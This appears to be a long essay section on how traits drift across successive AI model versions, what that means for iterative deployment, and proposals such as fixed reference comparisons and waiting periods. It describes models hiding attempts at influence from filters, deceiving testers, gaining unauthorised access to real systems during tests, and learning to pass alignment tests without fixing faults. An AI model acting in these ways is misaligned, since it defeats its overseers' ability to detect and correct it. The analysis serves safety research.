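One reply is that a model's motive to spread a trait doesn't ensure that the trait will spread. "Delve" reached podcasts across the English-speaking world with no motive behind it, and users reward flattery whether or not a model is trying to promote it. A trait that people like may easily spread further than one a model is trying to promote.

Developers can also filter out attempts at influence that they recognise. Suppose influence-seeking text starts as 0.1% of what a model writes and is 10 times as likely as other text to end up in the next model's training data. If each model reproduces the mix it learned from, the share rises to about 1% after one generation and 9% after two. Filtering out 95% of this text cuts the multiplier from 10 to 0.5, so the trait dies out, but filtering out only 80% leaves a multiplier of 2, and the trait still spreads.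 Mallen's argument therefore depends on how well a model can hide its attempts at influence, and subliminal learning suggests that some traits can pass through text that looks harmless.

Values could spread more easily between models that learn in use. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary text files, it can copy those files to start new agents like itself, without access to its weights. This is a drawback of readable notes, but Subramani and colleagues worry more about shared memories that nobody can read.

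### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences. If AI gradually takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its owner asks. The effects could also reinforce each other. For example, companies that need few workers could use their wealth to win laws that suit them, and AI-written media could make those laws seem normal.

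On this account, every model could pass a sensible release review while people lost influence over society. A review might show that a model does accounting safely and honestly, but it wouldn't cover what happens to politics once most accountants have lost their jobs.

The same technology could help people protect themselves. Someone with a trustworthy AI adviser could learn which laws threaten their interests and what to do about them, and voters and shareholders would still have their legal powers. But a company that keeps its human staff could lose business to a competitor that doesn't, even if both owners would prefer a world in which people kept their jobs. Slow change gives people more time to react, provided they still have enough power to act when they see the problem.

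The argument that AI could gradually disempower humans is plausible, but it concerns AI's total effect on society more than the traits one model passes to the next. Neither better release reviews nor a ban on continual learning would do much to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### Why continual learning has the same problem

In the warmth example, the final level of 40 depends on how strongly the chatbot influences its users, not on how often its developer updates it. With one version a year, the chatbot would take several years to get close to 40. A model that learned in use could change as fast as its users' tastes, but it would reach the same level. A developer who tested either model without studying its users would miss the cause of the drift.

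A model that learns separately from each user could form a feedback loop with each one. Qiu and colleagues point out that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. One person's chatbot might grow steadily warmer while another's grows colder, leaving the average unchanged. Influence through people therefore weakens the case for relying on release reviews, but it doesn't make continual learning easier to check.

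### Measuring influence that nobody can trace

Researchers can measure an influence on a population without tracing it through any individual. Yakura and colleagues did not need to know which podcasters used ChatGPT or where each had picked up "delve". But they benefited from an unusual period of about 18 months when millions of people used a single dominant model, GPT-3.5, with a distinctive vocabulary. With several popular chatbots that change every few months, a similar effect would be harder to detect and to attribute to one company.

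Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a developer might be able to calculate the strength of a model's influence from successive versions alone. The warmth of the first three versions in the example was 20, 30 and 35. The second increase was half the first, which gives an influence of 0.5. Subtracting half of the first version's warmth from the second's gives 30 − 10 = 20, the original preference. The method works only if nothing else is changing people's tastes, which is unlikely over several years.

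Randomly assigning users to different versions of the chatbot would give a more reliable answer. A company could give one group a model with a warmth of 20 and another group a model with a warmth of 40, then ask both groups to rate the same answers eight weeks later. If the second group preferred answers 10 points warmer than the first group did, the influence would be 10 divided by the 20-point difference between the models, or 0.5. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such experiments, and suggest that outsiders could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

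A developer could run a cheaper check with stored ratings, by taking pairs of answers that people compared in 2022 and showing them to similar people today. The answers are identical, so any difference must come from the raters. If the share choosing the more flattering answer had risen from 40% to 55%, about 170 judgements from each year would usually be enough to detect it. Some old answers will contain outdated facts or otherwise look dated, so the developer would need to choose the pairs carefully.

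### Older text, less exposed people and rival models

Text from before ChatGPT is the most secure anchor, because no later model can change it. Hardt's theory suggests that a modest amount could go a long way. Suppose each new model learns from a mixture in which a share λ comes from the previous model and the rest is human text that stays the same. The difference between the model and the human text after t rounds is then

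Pₜ − P* = λᵗ (P₀ − P*),

where Pₜ is the model's distribution over possible next words and P* is the distribution in the human text. With 90% model-written text, about 35% of the original difference remains after 10 rounds.

This works much less well if the developer keeps all the old model-written text in the training set. If the starting set and each later addition are the same size, and 10% of each addition is human text, about 81% of the difference remains after 10 rounds. New human text also counters drift less than old human text does, because its writers may have picked up habits from the models. A developer can include a fixed share of old human text in every round and use more of it as a permanent reference for tests.

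Hardt also proves that retraining can recover what people originally valued even when a model's influence on them is strong, if the training limits how far that influence can build up. But retraining mainly recovers the order of people's preferences, and the absolute levels can still change. People might still rank accurate answers above flattering ones while the model flatters them far more than it once did, so the result would do little to reassure a developer trying to limit flattery.

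People who seldom use AI could serve as a reference for current events and new kinds of request, which old text can't cover. But they probably differ from regular users in age, work and education, so a gap between the two groups wouldn't prove that chatbots caused it. AI also reaches them indirectly, through text it wrote and people who use it. A panel of such people would be most useful if the developer started it early and tracked how the gap changed, instead of comparing the two groups once.

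Comparing the users of different developers' models helps detect influence when those models differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If one company's users changed in a way that other companies' users didn't, its model would be an obvious possible cause, although people choose their own chatbots and the groups may have differed from the start.

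A company could also have each new model judged by people who normally use a rival's. Krueger and colleagues tested a similar idea, called context swapping, by moving learners between copies of an environment so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This largely removed the unwanted behaviour in their simple tests but did not work well in the simulated news service. A possible reason is that all the recommenders were changing their readers in similar ways, so each inherited readers whom another had already changed. The same problem could arise if rival chatbots all became warmer together, because a Claude user would then be no better than a ChatGPT user at noticing that ChatGPT was too warm.

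## What this means for iterative deployment as a safety strategy

OpenAI hopes to make its future models safe partly through iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models and using experience with each to make the next safer. Cross-version drift makes this harder, because a developer who misses a fault in one version may build the next version on top of it.

### The case for learning from use

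In 2019 OpenAI worried that people would misuse its language model GPT-2, so it released the model in stages, from a small version in February to the full one in November. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later attributed that caution to the company's earlier expectation that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any cognitive task, would arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers should treat today's models much more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now expects continuous progress, with AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. It also argues that nobody can predict every alignment problem from theory, so developers have to test their systems in the real world.

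A case from July 2026 supports that argument. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company first made available for limited internal use. During that use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. Because few people had access, OpenAI could stop and repair the model before releasing it more widely.

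Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, agrees with much of this but disputes the company's account of GPT-2. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company* reports him saying that the gradual release, with lessons shared at each stage, was already iterative deployment and that its caution was justified. He also thought the new account shifted the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reports his concern that OpenAI would lean towards releasing a model unless it had indisputable evidence of immediate danger. Slow drift rarely provides such evidence, and the testers who found GPT-4o slightly "off" before its sycophantic update was released had none.

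OpenAI's leaders have since moved some way towards Brundage's position. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer thinks that learning can keep up at the present speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention has time to catch up.

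### What has to go right

Iterative deployment works if people notice and survive a model's failures, and the developer finds and fixes the cause before later versions inherit it. Recent cases show that even a careful company can struggle to meet any of these conditions.

A developer can take months to notice a failure even when it has a record of it. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems four times. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one of these incidents happened in January 2026 but the company found it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant ones because Anthropic did not realise that those tests also had internet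 access.

Knowing about a fault doesn't guarantee a timely fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents, including the one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its published assessments of earlier models, but later models still had them.

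OpenAI's models' habit of mentioning goblins shows that a fault can take a long time to trace, even when it is a word that a computer can count. It also shows how much easier iterative deployment is when failures are harmless. Restoring an old version can stop flattery or mentions of goblins, but it can't recover stolen data or stop a copy of the model that is already running outside the company's control.

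### When iteration fails

The best-known argument against relying on iterative deployment is John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive, because people can usually fix the problems they can see. He concludes that AI kills everyone mostly in futures where iteration fails, so people who want to reduce extinction risk should concentrate on those futures.

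Iterative deployment could fail because AI improves too quickly for anyone to react, because a model deceives the people testing it, or simply because a problem stays hidden. Training on human approval increases this last risk, since a model can earn approval by hiding a fault.

Some invented numbers show the force of the argument. Suppose there is an 80% chance that iteration works, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 20% chance that it fails, in which case the risk is 50%. The total risk is

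0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%,

and 10 of the 10.8 percentage points come from the cases where iteration fails. Halving the risk in the cases where iteration works would save only 0.4 points. Research on the other cases would achieve as much by reducing their risk by just 4%, from 50% to 48%.

One reply is that even 4% may be too much to expect, because technical progress usually comes from trial and error, and research that can't use it may achieve very little. Where to put the effort then depends on how tractable each kind of research is, as well as where the risk lies.

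Another reply is that feedback is a matter of degree, and researchers can often turn a problem they can't easily iterate on into one they can. Nautiyal's "frobnitz" experiment did this on a small scale. The attribution methods mostly failed, but this did no harm, and someone can now try to improve them. Similarly, even if developers have to get the first truly dangerous system right, they can still learn from the harmless systems before it. This is the most convincing reply, although it relies on small or weak models resembling dangerous ones in the ways that matter.

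*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers whether a developer could carefully iterate from a fairly powerful, mostly corrigible AI to a fully corrigible one. A mostly corrigible AI accepts correction, at least in situations like those in its training. The essay explores the idea tentatively, and it calls trying to build a corrigible superintelligence reckless and likely to fail. The approach would need each model to accept correction at least as readily as the one before. A small drift towards resisting correction would make each later correction harder.

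### Visible, hidden and delayed drift

Iterative deployment works reasonably well for drift that people can see. Users complain about a verbal habit or a change in tone, the company looks for the cause, and the next version or the one after improves. The harm in the meantime is usually modest.

Wentworth's point about hidden problems applies more directly to drift that nobody notices. But drift often stays hidden for ordinary reasons, such as a review that compares each version only with the previous one, or raters whose own standards have shifted. A developer can uncover much of this drift without having to outwit a deceptive model, by comparing the new version with an old one and having new raters repeat old judgements.

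Traits that nobody measures would remain hidden, as would any that a model shows only when it thinks it isn't being tested. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, repeatedly training and testing models this way will raise the scores without fixing the underlying fault.

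A third difficulty is that some traits do little harm until a model becomes more capable. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in one of every 1,000 suitable situations, but only one attempt in a million succeeds. Harm then occurs once in a billion situations, and the developer may never see it. If a later version makes attempts just as often but succeeds one time in 10, harm becomes 100,000 times as common, even though the trait hasn't drifted. A developer who tracked only harm would have seen a long, reassuring safety record and missed the warning that counting failed attempts would have given.

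METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has raised a similar concern about Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

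Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR says its conclusions did not change.

If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, that reason will stop applying as capabilities grow, and it may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much greater access to private data, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the relevant abilities were also becoming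 harder to measure. A developer could therefore lose the protection of weak capabilities without knowing exactly when.

Experience with older models is poor evidence in this situation, as Anthropic partly concedes. Its risk report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Both views can be right, so a good record with today's systems does not settle whether his doubt is correct.

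### How many versions inherit a fault

Even a fault that is visible and harmless can spread if new versions start training faster than the developer can repair the old ones. As an illustration, suppose that finding and fixing a cause takes 16 weeks, about as long as it took OpenAI to trace the goblins. If a new version starts training every 12 weeks, about one will start before the fix is ready. If a version starts every two weeks, about eight will. The average number is

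n = T / I,

where T is the time needed to find and fix the cause and I is the interval between starts.

The fault can affect eight versions without going through eight rounds of growth, because a new model has to finish training and produce some output before it can influence another. If that takes eight weeks, only two generations fit into the 16 weeks, and most of the eight versions inherited the fault from the same older models. If each generation makes the fault 20% more common, it becomes 1.44 times as common after two generations and 4.3 times as common after a chain of eight. Cursor's updates to Composer could produce the longer chain, and so could a model that learns in use.

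The gaps between releases in autumn 2026 were closer to the two-week case than to the 12-week one. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. It had released Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users three weeks earlier. At a pace of four models in seven weeks, Google DeepMind would release between seven and nine models in 16 weeks.

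Release dates don't show when training started, and some of those four models may have shared most of their training. A short interval between releases can also mean that several teams are working in parallel, without learning from each other's latest model. The number of releases is therefore a rough upper estimate of how far a fault could spread.

Outside reviewers have trouble keeping up with this pace. The Anthropic report assessed risk as of 15 July, and METR published its first review of it 14 weeks later, on 20 October. Even a review that is accurate about the models it covers can come out after the company has moved on to others.

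### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes restoring some of this time through US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models in general. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

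The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies already do this when a model writes code to filter training data. At the extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

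Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself, which could become longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026) finds this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, because the waits would total only 84 days even on the optimistic assumption that dangerous capabilities are still six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off.

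Two estimates of the effect use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for two milestones, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
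|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, with a 60-day wait |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because every new model has to wait. But research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one waiting, so the total is not much longer. Gould and Bostock point out that this is much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. The forecasts are uncertain, and Lifland stresses that his figures are the middle of a wide range.

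Waiting also has a limited effect on drift because older models stay in use. If a trait first appears in the new version, the developer has a chance to find it before that version designs rewards or chooses data for its successor. But if the trait has been building up for several versions, the older model still doing that work has most of it too. The proposal also targets research use, so if the public can use the new model during the wait, ratings and web text would continue to accumulate, and flattery is most likely to spread through those.

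Public use during the wait might reveal faults that tests had missed. Fourteen days would have been plenty of time to notice GPT-4o's sycophancy. But even 90 days is shorter than the 16 weeks in the illustration, so a fault as hard to trace as the goblins could still be there when the wait ends.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. The company could then use those weights only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems with memory and long tasks take longer to emerge. The hash would also let the auditor check that the weights in use are the ones the company tested, which outsiders usually can't do today.

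Under this plan, the developer could keep training the same model during the wait. If the plan also blocked further training, companies would have a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. New research ideas would also accumulate and then enter the next model all at once. Larger jumps between versions make changes easier to detect, but they weaken OpenAI's argument that each system is a good guide to the next.

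David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that companies have shaped rules to suit themselves. The criticism is partly fair for audits and risk assessments, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small rival. It is less fair for the waiting period, which would mainly restrict the companies with the most capable models.

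People who want stricter rules worry about capture too. A common alternative to fixed waits is to require a safety case, an argument that a particular model will not cause serious harm, and to halt development if auditors find it unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that commercial pressure would push auditors to approve models anyway. Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes might not work as well as expected. A fixed wait avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the risk, but it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones.

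### What the strategy would need, and what it would cost

Comparing every new version with a fixed reference makes slow drift much easier to detect, and is probably the cheapest improvement. The developer has to rerun the old model or store its answers, and pay people whose standards have not shifted with the product to do some of the judging. Permanent tests also lose value as models learn to recognise them, so staff have to keep writing new ones.

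A company has to keep old versions available for comparison and for rollbacks. Storing them is inexpensive, since a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model is much more expensive, because it occupies chips that could serve paying customers, and engineers have to keep old software working. Every stored copy could also be stolen. A company could keep a few reference versions ready to run and the rest in secure storage, though rolling back to one of the stored versions would take longer.

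Tracing a fault is easier if the developer records where each training example came from, including which model wrote it, when, and what reward or whose approval led to its inclusion. These labels take little space. It is harder to get every team to apply them consistently and to decide how long to keep users' conversations, since keeping them can help an investigation but also creates a privacy risk.

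Anthropic's search for the cybersecurity incidents illustrates the work involved when records are incomplete. After finding the January case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. If each review cost one cent, an invented figure, the second stage would have cost $92,000, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. A reliable record of which tests could reach the internet might have led Anthropic to the January incident in its first search, but no developer can keep similar records for the web.

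Waiting between versions is likely to be the most burdensome requirement. If the search takes 16 weeks, a developer who wants no more than one new version to start before the fix is ready would have to start versions 16 weeks apart, or about three a year. Customers would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes, and competitors could move ahead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

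A developer could instead delay using new data in training. It might release a model every two weeks but keep ratings and outputs less than 16 weeks old out of training, so that investigators had time to find a fault before a successor learned from it. The models would then learn from older feedback, which Cursor found makes this kind of training less reliable. The delay also wouldn't cover models that grade answers or write training code, so those would need a separate delay. But delaying data would be much less burdensome than holding back every release, and unlike delaying research use alone, it would protect against slow drift.

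Monitoring effects on society is slower still. A company that releases a new version every two weeks would release about four more before it finished an eight-week study that randomly assigned people to different versions. People assigned to older versions would be left with an outdated product, and some would switch to a competitor. A company also has little commercial reason to look for evidence that its product is changing its customers. Governments or universities could pay for these studies, but they would need access to the older models and permission to assign people to them.
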